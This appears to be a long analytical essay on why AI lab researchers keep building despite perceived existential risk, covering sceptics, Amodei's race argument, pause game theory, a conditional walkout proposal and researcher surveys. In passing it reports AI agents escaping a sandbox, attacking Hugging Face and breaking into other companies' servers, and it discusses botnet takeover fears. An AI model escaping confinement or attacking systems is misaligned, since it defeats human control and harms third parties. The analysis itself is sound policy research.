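After the summer's hacks, a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee went viral in September for claiming that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030. Sceptics responded to both the hacks and the claim, and many objected to the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) called it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues.

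Academics often blamed missing safeguards. UW News' *Q&A* (2026) interviewed five researchers at the University of Washington. Franziska Roesner, who works on computer security, was somewhat alarmed that companies were running complex connected systems without standard safeguards, and said the results would not surprise security experts. Noah Smith said people had heard that the AI had escaped but knew too little about how it had been confined. Chirag Shah was more worried, and warned that there might be no time to "react, fix or reverse" the harm.

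A flaw in the sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company. A better sandbox would probably have stopped them, but the two sides of the argument about control disagree about whether engineers can keep building good enough sandboxes as models get better at finding flaws in them.

Some objections questioned the idea of existential risk itself. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard way of breaking down a risk:

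risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The exposure, or what could be lost, is enormous if it includes every future human life. But Benthall objects that nobody has defined the hazard precisely, because "AI" is too vague a term, and that more mundane harms are far likelier. The charge of vagueness is fair against much public debate but weaker against Bengio and colleagues, who describe the kind of agent they fear in some detail. An undefined hazard also leaves the risk unknown, which doesn't mean the risk is small.

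The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argues that nobody has convincingly explained how even a superintelligent machine that wanted power would kill everyone. A reader could agree and still worry about losing control of AI, which could happen without extinction. Marcus also thinks that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic sincerely believe in the danger, so his scepticism is not evidence that lab staff are sceptical too.

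Less careful responses came from social media, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, answered three of them in July. Some people called the attack a marketing stunt. The columnist replied that OpenAI had taken days to notice it and that law enforcement had become involved. Others said that models have no intentions. The columnist answered that labs can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them, and that the models were going to greater and greater lengths to achieve the objectives they had been trained on. Still others said that the agents were only imitating hacker stories in their training data. The columnist replied that people should worry more if fiction about dangerous AI can cause what it describes.

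### What the view predicts

If lab researchers commonly consider the danger and disagree, many capabilities researchers should be able to explain instrumental convergence and still report little alarm. Respondents to University College London's survey of the field may include both such people and researchers who have never heard of the idea. Nearly all the sceptics above work outside the leading labs, so they show that an informed person can reject the danger, but not how many lab staff do.

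If this view is right, the labs' documents should name a danger and argue that it is small for now, as OpenAI did when it gave WebGPT, an early language model, access to the web. Because that argument is only about the present, a lab that believes in iterative deployment should also revisit it with each more capable model, say what would make it stop, and change its practice when that happens. If a lab repeats the old reasoning after its models have learned to break into other companies' servers, considered disagreement becomes a less convincing explanation of its behaviour.

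## The view that researchers see the danger and build anyway

Some researchers may accept that advanced AI is dangerous and still build it because they think it will arrive whether or not they help. If they are right, they would lose their influence by stopping, and the danger would remain. This is one answer to the commenter who asked why OpenAI's leaders would keep building AI if they did not dismiss existential risk.

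Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in two essays in autumn 2026. He was defending Anthropic's strategy, so the essays are only indirect evidence of what its capabilities researchers think.

### The race argument

Amodei argues that other developers will continue if one stops, that it is better to have a careful lab at the front than a careless one, and that safety research needs strong models.

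In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a company that refuses to build AI withholds its benefits from people or leaves the technology to "authoritarian powers", but that building too fast is reckless. He described Anthropic's strategy as a middle way, a "race to the top" in which a careful company succeeds commercially and gets other companies to compete on safety.

He explained how this is meant to work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Many recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few do, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks a lab can have this effect when it is behind, but has more influence when it leads.

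The claim about research explains why Amodei rejected calls for a pause in 2023. In his view, the models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". That is a reason to study existing models, but it does not justify hurrying towards stronger ones. Amodei partly accepts this, since he now wants to slow down and use the time for alignment research.

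Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents with similar faults and greater abilities could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. So he accepts the argument for future systems and sees signs of the problem in present ones.

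He still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

### Two games

A simple model shows how two labs could both see the danger and build anyway. Each lab chooses whether to pause or build without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for a lab, after allowing for any harm the lab expects from AI.

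| Outcome | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 8 each | 10 each |
| Both build | 4 each | 4 each |
| Only one builds | builder 10, pauser 2 | builder 8, pauser 2 |

In Game A, if its rival pauses, a lab gets 10 by building and 8 by pausing. If its rival builds, the lab gets 4 by building and 2 by pausing. Building is better by 2 in either case, so both labs build and get 4 each, although they would get 8 each if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

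Shared awareness of the danger changes nothing here, because the numbers already include the danger. Suppose the danger is common knowledge, meaning that both labs know of it, each knows that the other knows, and so on. Each lab can then be sure that the other has the same reason to build.

In Game B, a lab does best by doing whatever the other does. Let p be the probability it gives to the other lab pausing. Its expected results are:

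pausing: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

building: 8p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 4p

A lab does better by pausing only when p, the probability that its rival pauses, is above one half. Two labs that fear the technology but distrust each other will therefore both build. If each learns that the other would also prefer to pause together, and each knows the other has learned this, p may rise enough for both to pause. But a lab that still expects its rival to build does better by building too.

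The games differ in how much a lab gains by building alone. A lab may consider building alone the best outcome if it trusts itself to build safely, as in Game A, but prefer a joint pause if it expects to lose control of its own system, as in Game B. Persuading researchers that their own model is dangerous, and not just their rivals' models, could therefore turn Game A into Game B.

Outside rules can also change the outcome. If a government took 3 points from any lab that built in Game A, a lone builder would get 7 points and two builders would get 1 each, so pausing would be better whatever the rival did. A lab can therefore sincerely ask the government to restrain every lab, including itself, while building as fast as it can.

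In reality, there are more than two labs, and they can slow down without stopping and can respond to what their rivals do.

### Anthropic's slowdown

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic governments and industry would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. In June, Stokel-Walker (2026) had reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that the company wanted labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown.

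Part 2 outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit both recursive self-improvement and the overall pace of development. Anthropic also took steps of its own, which Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, summarises:

- It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January.
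- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- It began moving more than 100 more technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to alignment, security and safeguards.
- It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's model estimate that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

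The group expects the 14-day wait to have more effect. If Anthropic keeps to it while AI takes over AI research, the group estimates that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group thinks would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are very uncertain.

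Amodei and the forecasters can both be right, because a company that delays may lose much of its lead and hardly slow the field. A company acting alone in Game A faces the same difficulty.

### Whether racing creates the race

The race argument treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed, but critics reply that Anthropic helped cause it. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first".

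The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark chairs, gave its own reasons the same day in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The institute points out that Anthropic warned in 2023 that using AI for AI research could accelerate catastrophic risks. That same year, Anthropic promised investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching" in a presentation that was leaked. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, accuses Anthropic of starting and accelerating the pursuit of self-improving AI. He wants the company to stop and to press for laws that also bind its competitors.

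Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore draws other companies into both a race to the top on safety and a race to superintelligence. If a lab can set a good example from second place, as Amodei says, it has less reason to lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic is currently winning. A leading company is more responsible for the pace than one struggling to keep up.

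Amodei replies that the overall risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist, and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Nobody can check the first claim directly, because a world without Anthropic can't be observed. Its main rivals, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, existed before it did, but Anthropic may well have made them move faster.

Tegmark, Guillaume Verdon and Gary Marcus all signed the statement and share a distrust of one company, but their views of the danger differ. Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Marcus doubts that AI will kill everyone.

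Nate Soares, also a signatory, makes a more limited objection. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026), he says he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than others. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must do everything possible to "change the circumstances". By this standard, a lab can use the race to justify its work only while it is trying hard to end the race.

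Amodei's proposals are such an attempt, but critics question how hard Anthropic is trying. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports the Center for AI Safety's charges that the company lobbied to weaken AI safety bills and in February dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks. A company that expects its rivals to continue has an obvious reason to avoid such a pledge. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI impossible, but without the pledge that assurance depends largely on the company's own judgement.

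### Safety staff as cover

*The MisAnthropic Statement* also accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. A related criticism is that safety researchers' work at any lab may make the company look careful, help it resist stricter rules, and attract idealistic engineers who end up making models more capable. Amodei's story about recruits gives this worry some support, because if responsible practices attract talented people, the practices spread but the lab also becomes a stronger competitor.

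Safety researchers can answer that if they left, the labs would carry on with fewer people able to test the models. Capabilities researchers would also have fewer worried colleagues to talk to informally, and nobody outside the company could see reckless behaviour early enough to report it. These are good reasons to stay only if the safety researchers can change decisions or are willing to speak publicly when they cannot.

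### The lead over China

The US government applies the race argument to countries. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

Such a fear makes a joint pause harder even in Game B. Suppose that pausing alone is worth −6 instead of 2. Pausing then gives 16p − 6 and building still gives 4 + 4p, so a country should pause only if it is more than five-sixths sure that the other will. Pausing now requires more trust than before, which makes ways of checking compliance more important.

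Bessent's argument depends on the assumption that China will keep developing AI whatever the United States does. The AI Futures Project would test that assumption. Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seems determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

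ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In September he wrote that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. American companies could not take that long without losing their lead unless they also slowed China. Amodei proposes trying to coordinate with China while continuing export controls. The AI Futures Project thinks many years are necessary, which makes an agreement even more important.

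The government has supported some precautions. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and with recommending steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, though neither measure requires anyone to pause.

### A conditional walkout

Individual researchers face a similar problem. One who resigns alone, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic in September 2026, gives up a job and may hardly slow the company. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online, suggests a pledge to leave capabilities work for at least K months, which would take effect only if at least N employees of each leading lab signed. The proposal leaves both numbers open. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety research.

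A website would check that signatories worked at a lab and keep their names secret until the condition was met. Meanwhile, it would publish the number of signatures from each company, without naming the companies. The list of labs includes Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as the main American ones.

If two labs could bind themselves in this way, the pledge would work even in Game A. A lab that signed would get 8 if the other signed and 4 if the other did not, while a lab that refused would always get 4. But nothing would force researchers to keep their promise once the walkout began, and some might prefer to stay at work while others left.

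The proposal also faces practical obstacles. Participants could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse than dismissal. The proposer had no real way to confirm where people work without any risk of alerting their employers.

A commenter doubted that a walkout would achieve much if progress depends mainly on computing power and data. The commenter estimated that less trustworthy labs were only two to five months behind, so a year-long pause would need people at those labs to join. The proposer agreed that the researchers' power to slow progress might be shrinking.

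The proposer could not lead the project and suggested first surveying lab employees about what terms they would accept. Employees have since signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, but signing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work. Even so, a refusal to join a walkout would be ambiguous, because an employee might refuse either because they see no danger or because they cannot risk their visa.

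### What the view predicts

If this view is right, concern should be high inside the labs, including among capabilities researchers. They should be able to explain how a capable agent could escape control and say they expect this to be a serious risk. Many should also want governments or other outside bodies to restrain all the labs at once.

If this view is right, we would expect labs to keep connecting agents to the internet and training them on metrics, adding only precautions that don't make them fall behind their rivals. They would make larger changes only when their rivals had to make them too.

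Requests for regulation are weak evidence by themselves, because they are also good publicity. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, as saying that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. A lab that builds only because its rivals do should welcome an enforceable rule that binds them all, even an expensive one. If it opposes such rules without offering a workable alternative, competition is probably not its main reason for building.

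The most useful question to ask individual researchers is whether they would stop if everyone else did. Someone who sees the danger and builds only because of competition should say yes, while someone who thinks the danger is small has no reason to.

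## What surveys of AI researchers show

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so nobody needed to worry about losing to a rival. This came close to asking whether they would stop if everyone else did.

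About 35% wanted slower progress, including 5% who wanted it much slower, while 27% preferred the current speed and 39% wanted it faster. People who see the danger and build only because of competition should have preferred a slower pace. Most respondents did not, so competition is a poor explanation of why AI researchers in general carried on. It could still explain why people at the leading labs did, since their views may differ from the field's.

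Almost all the large surveys are limited because they sample people who publish research, not people who train the biggest models. The two largest seem to contradict each other. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, more than a third of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In a survey by University College London, about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry.

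### Probabilities of disaster

Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had, in the previous year, published in one of six leading venues, such as the conference NeurIPS. They offered payment, and 2,778 people (about 15% of those contacted) took part. The survey was the third in a series that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, began in 2016.

In the main question, respondents supposed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The survey's examples of these two extremes were rapid growth in human flourishing and human extinction.

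Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Some 58% of respondents put the probability at 5% or more, and 38% at 10% or more. The share of researchers who count as "concerned" therefore depends heavily on the probability used as the threshold.

Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

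Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions about extinction. These questions also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, so a respondent could give a high estimate without expecting everyone to die.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Share who answered 10% or more |
|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 38% |
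| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 47%, or 41% with another wording |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 51% |

In the last two rows, the estimate for extinction through loss of control of AI is higher than the estimate for extinction from AI by any means. Both cannot be right, because the second includes the first. Different people answered the two questions, so the four-point gap may be chance. The estimate for loss of control may also be higher because describing how a disaster would happen makes it easier to imagine.

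Researchers were more pessimistic in 2022, when 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance and the mean estimate was 14%, even though they expected powerful AI later. The year by which they gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues, but the 2023 respondents from those two venues had much the same opinions as the rest, so the wider sample probably does not explain the change.

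### The one greatest worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues in London thought earlier surveys had asked researchers for too many predictions. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they wanted to know what researchers cared about and how their opinions compared with the public's. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to a public repository since 2020, and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. They ran the survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and offered no payment.

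The published response rate of 7.6% is based on the 7,595 surveys that people started. The team could use 4,260 of these, which is 4.3% of the number of people invited. Of these 4,260 respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or government.

The researchers surveyed were more optimistic about AI than the public. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In an official survey of the British public the year before, the figures were 57% and 28%.

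The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three categories to each answer. The largest were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk made up 3.4%, or roughly 126 people.

That figure is a little too low as a count of everyone worried about advanced AI getting out of hand, because several nearby categories contain similar fears:

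- alignment and control, 4.0%
- advanced AI, 2.0%
- unspecified fears about safety, 1.6%
- disempowerment, 1.0%

Together with existential risk, these categories add up to 12.0%. The true share must be lower if any answer fell into more than one of the five, and many probably did. The percentages for all 51 categories add up to about 137%, so the average answer fell into between one and two of them. The related categories also include milder concerns. One respondent in "alignment and control" worried about using AI for increasingly important decisions without knowing whether it served our interests, a concern that could apply to a bank's lending software.

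Some respondents had plainly considered the idea of a rogue AI and rejected it. One wrote that they were not worried about anything like HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but about people using much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit. The team classified this answer as malicious use. It is an example of the considered disagreement that Narayanan and Kapoor defend at length.

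### How both results can be true

Estimating how likely one event is differs from naming a greatest worry, which requires comparing many worries. For example, someone can put the lifetime chance of a serious house fire at 10% and still name the mortgage as their biggest worry about the house.

A hypothetical researcher assigns a probability of 30% to extremely good outcomes, 40% to good ones, 15% to neutral ones, 5% to bad ones and 10% to extremely bad ones. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, she would be among both the 68% who were optimistic on balance and the 38% who saw a substantial chance of disaster. With the same views, she could say in the London survey that the benefits outweigh the risks and name "fake news" as her greatest worry, because she sees it every day. Those answers would put her among the 87% and outside the 3.4%.

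The survey that produced the alarming probabilities also provides direct evidence that many researchers have priorities much like London's. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information such as deepfakes came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79%. In a ranking by how many people felt extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh. AI systems with the wrong goals gaining power and reducing the role of humans in decisions came tenth.

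UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own account of the written answers, sensibly says that the answers were valuable for showing how researchers currently perceive risk, not for predicting anything. The probability question better shows whether researchers accept that future systems could be dangerous, while the worry question better shows what is on their minds.

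O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" in the sense of Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that people can keep control of AI. That does not follow from the ranking, because a researcher who puts misinformation first may also believe that people will eventually lose control.

About half the survey's respondents (51%) thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, but the term usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%). But they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible and, as Tech Brew (2025) noted, to see more benefits than risks.

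The same group may contain a few researchers who are frightened and many who are enthusiastic. But the result suggests that believing in powerful AI is not enough to make most researchers want to slow down. Many who dismiss existential risk may do so because they doubt that AI will ever be capable enough to pose it. Among researchers who did not think AGI inevitable, 10% complained of hype, compared with 2% of those who did.

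### Effects of wording

Critics of the survey by Grace and colleagues say its questions influenced the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to asking researchers for the probability of extinction at all, arguing that such a question promotes the idea it is supposed to measure. The article linked the survey to effective altruism, whose critics say its preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and privacy violations.

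O'Donovan and colleagues also object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as experts on the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. They point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Its funders included Open Philanthropy, a large donor to work on the dangers of advanced AI.

Katja Grace answered questions about the survey's methods in October 2025 (Grace, 2025). *FAQ*, by O'Donovan and colleagues, recommends her reply as an interesting response on the choices behind both surveys. The survey paper already contains much of the defence of those choices. Its main question offered extremely good outcomes alongside extremely bad ones and did not present extinction as the expected result. The researchers gave different wordings to random groups of respondents to see how much the wording mattered. On each of the four questions about disaster,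 a majority of respondents gave it at least a 5% chance.

This rebuts the charge that one loaded question produced the whole result, but the numbers may still be inaccurate. The same paper reports two cases in which wording made a very large difference.

Respondents' forecasts depended on how the question was asked. Half gave the year by which a milestone would have a certain probability of being reached, and the other half gave the probability of reaching it by a certain year. The first group's answers implied an even chance that machines would outdo people at every task within 17 years, while the second group's implied 34 years.

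The surveyors asked some AI researchers when machines would be better than people at every task, and others when machines would be better at every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the answers should be close, but they were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

Estimates of the probability of extinction may be even less stable. Grace and colleagues cite work in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI using different wordings. The graduates' estimates fell dramatically when the question included examples of very unlikely events with their odds, and answers varied between wordings by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway. Still, a median of 5% is best understood as "unlikely, but far from impossible", and it would be unwise to base a calculation on the difference between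 5% and 2%.

The wording of a question affects written answers too. "What one thing" makes people leave out their other worries, and the word "worries" steers them towards what already annoys them. If the team had asked for the worst thing that AI could plausibly do, many of the same people might have mentioned extinction.

### People who did not answer

Both surveys are also subject to non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ from those who do not. Suppose Grace and colleagues had invited 1,000 researchers. At their 15% response rate, 150 would have replied, and 57 of those (38%) would have given at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The share among all 1,000 could then be anywhere from about 6% (57 researchers), if none of the other 850 shared that concern, to about 91% (907 researchers), if all of them did.

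Arithmetic alone cannot narrow that range, but the extremes are implausible. A more useful exercise is to ask how different the two groups' willingness to reply would have to be. Let c be the concerned share of those who replied, and let k be how many times as likely a concerned researcher was to reply as any other. If the concerned share of everyone invited is s, then

c = ks / (ks + 1 − s)

and therefore

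s = c / (c + k(1 − c)).

With c at 38%, this gives the following results.

| Concerned researchers' likelihood of replying, compared with others | Concerned share of everyone invited |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 55% |
| Equally likely | 38% |
| Twice as likely | 23% |
| Three times as likely | 17% |
| Ten times as likely | 6% |

The last row could only be true if nearly every concerned researcher in the field had replied. Even if concerned researchers were three times as likely to reply as others, about one in six of all the researchers invited would still put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. That would be a large minority for a danger of this size.

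Grace and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by revealing little about the subject before people agreed to take part, which made it harder for worried researchers to select themselves. They found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, and saw no sign of a bias large enough to change the results much. These checks are reassuring but incomplete, because researchers of the same age and country can have opposite opinions about AI.

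The London survey had a lower response rate, and the paper acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. Its main finding is still robust to differences in who replied. If people whose greatest worry is existential risk were only half as likely to reply as others, their true share would be 6.6% instead of 3.4%. For them to make up half the field, they would have to be about 28 times less likely to reply, which is hard to imagine of people with a strong fear about AI.

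### Earlier and smaller surveys

Other surveys of researchers mostly found the same mix of optimism and concern, though their numbers differ. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from two leading conferences, and 524 of 2,652 took part. The median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 2% chance, compared with 5% in the 2023 survey, and thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

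In 2022 Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in computational linguistics, the field that produced language models, about a less extreme disaster. Of 327 respondents, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Respondents could agree even if they thought the chance was tiny, so agreement implies less concern than an estimated probability of 10%.

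Forecasting skill also seems to affect people's estimates. Karger and colleagues asked people to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Superforecasters know less about AI, but they have more practice at avoiding exaggerated estimates of rare events. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

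Bao and colleagues (2025) grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw risks and benefits, rather than using probabilities. The largest group, at 40.9%, was "ambivalent", meaning its members saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 21.2% of the public fell into that group. Another 20.6% of the scientists were positive, and 9.5% were sceptical.

The Pew Research Center compared the views of 1,013 people it classed as AI experts with those of the American public. The experts were more optimistic, but both groups wanted more regulation. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 members, and 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. In the same survey, 77% gave priority to systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI.

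That first AAAI result gives researchers a reason to be calm that is independent of the safety arguments. Researchers who think present methods will stall can accept the whole case against powerful agents and still feel no urgency, because they don't expect anyone to build such agents soon. They should worry more if the methods keep working.

### Changes since 2024

Researchers answered the two largest surveys in October 2023 and in the summer of 2024, before the browser agents of 2025 and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. AI Impacts published a new analysis of its survey in December 2024, but it used the same answers from 2023.

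More recent results suggest less optimism. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a survey of the public and of people who work on AI and language technologies, found that 33% of these practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of Pew's experts. It found no area of life, including medicine and the economy, where a majority of practitioners expected an overall benefit.

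The public's favourable share was also lower than in Pew's survey, at 10% instead of 17%, so the lower share among practitioners may not reflect a loss of confidence specific to AI's builders. Both differences may come from the wording of the questions, the choice of respondents, or a general souring towards AI. Practitioners were still more positive than the public in almost every respect.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier models. If the sample is representative, support for a slowdown has spread well beyond campaigners and Anthropic's staff.

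The comparison with 2023, when 35% wanted slower progress, is limited because the questions differed. Grace and colleagues asked which speed of AI progress overall would make people most optimistic, and the current speed was an option. A question about frontier models concerns only a handful of companies, so an academic might want to slow OpenAI down without wanting any delay to their own work on medical images. The two figures can be read as a trend only if similar people answered similar questions at similar response rates.

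Researchers' opinions may well have changed after the summer's events, which provided the evidence from working systems that many had said was missing. If so, the surveys of 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to what researchers think now. They are still useful for understanding what researchers thought when the labs decided to give their models browsers and command lines.

### How much respondents had considered

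These surveys mostly measured opinions rather than knowledge, but a few answers bear on the view that researchers have not taken in the danger. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, and only 7.6% about when it would arrive.

The paper uses these figures to argue that people with an ideological interest in the subject did not dominate the sample. The figures also mean that about nine in ten of the respondents whose probability estimates made headlines had not studied the question in depth. This applies to the reassuring answers as much as the alarming ones.

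Respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, but people who already worry about it may think about it more. Severin Field's 2025 survey of familiarity is a better test.

When researchers were asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 11% said "almost entirely" and 44% said "to a large extent". The question did not specify whose concerns it meant, and some researchers may have been thinking of laypeople whose fears come from films. Even so, few of the researchers had thought extensively about the danger, and over half attributed concern about it largely to misunderstanding. They seem more like the researchers David Krueger remembers than like people who have weighed the case and found a flaw in it.

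Other answers fit considered disagreement better. Grace and colleagues gave respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Most agreed that the argument pointed to a serious problem, with 41% calling the problem very important and 13% calling it among the most important in the field. Most also thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today.

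Bengio held almost exactly this position in the years after *Superintelligence*, when he thought the worry valid but not pressing. The position is also consistent with support for safety research in general, because a researcher can want the work done and assume that someone else will do it. About 70% of respondents wanted society to give such research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

### The three practices

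The two largest surveys had no question on whether it is dangerous to connect a powerful AI to the internet, build it to act on its own or train it to maximise a number, although each practice came up indirectly.

Russell's argument is the closest to the warning about metrics, but respondents judged a summary of a problem with highly advanced AI. They did not say whether labs' current rewards are an example of that problem, or whether anyone should stop using them. A researcher who trains models with reinforcement learning could call the problem very important without thinking it applies to their own work.

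On agency, Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that some of the best AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits connected with risk. The median answer was at least 50% for every trait except "take actions to attain power", though respondents disagreed widely about that one. So many researchers in 2023 apparently either doubted the central prediction of instrumental convergence or hadn't encountered the argument for it, and the survey cannot show which.

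Internet access appeared in the survey only as a sign of progress. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 39 tasks, including folding laundry and two that involved answering factual questions with the help of the web.

The London respondents in companies were more likely than those in universities to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). This could mean that people closer to the products are less frightened of them. But "companies" covers every firm whose staff post papers, from a start-up that analyses crop photographs to OpenAI, and the leading labs publish less of their work than universities do, so these answers may not represent the views of researchers at those labs.

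Studies that recruit risk experts have not solved this problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgements of 272 specialists from around the world, nearly all with at least two years' work on AI risk. Of those who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and 9 at frontier AI companies. If one of those 9 changed their answer, the result for the company group would shift by 11 percentage points.

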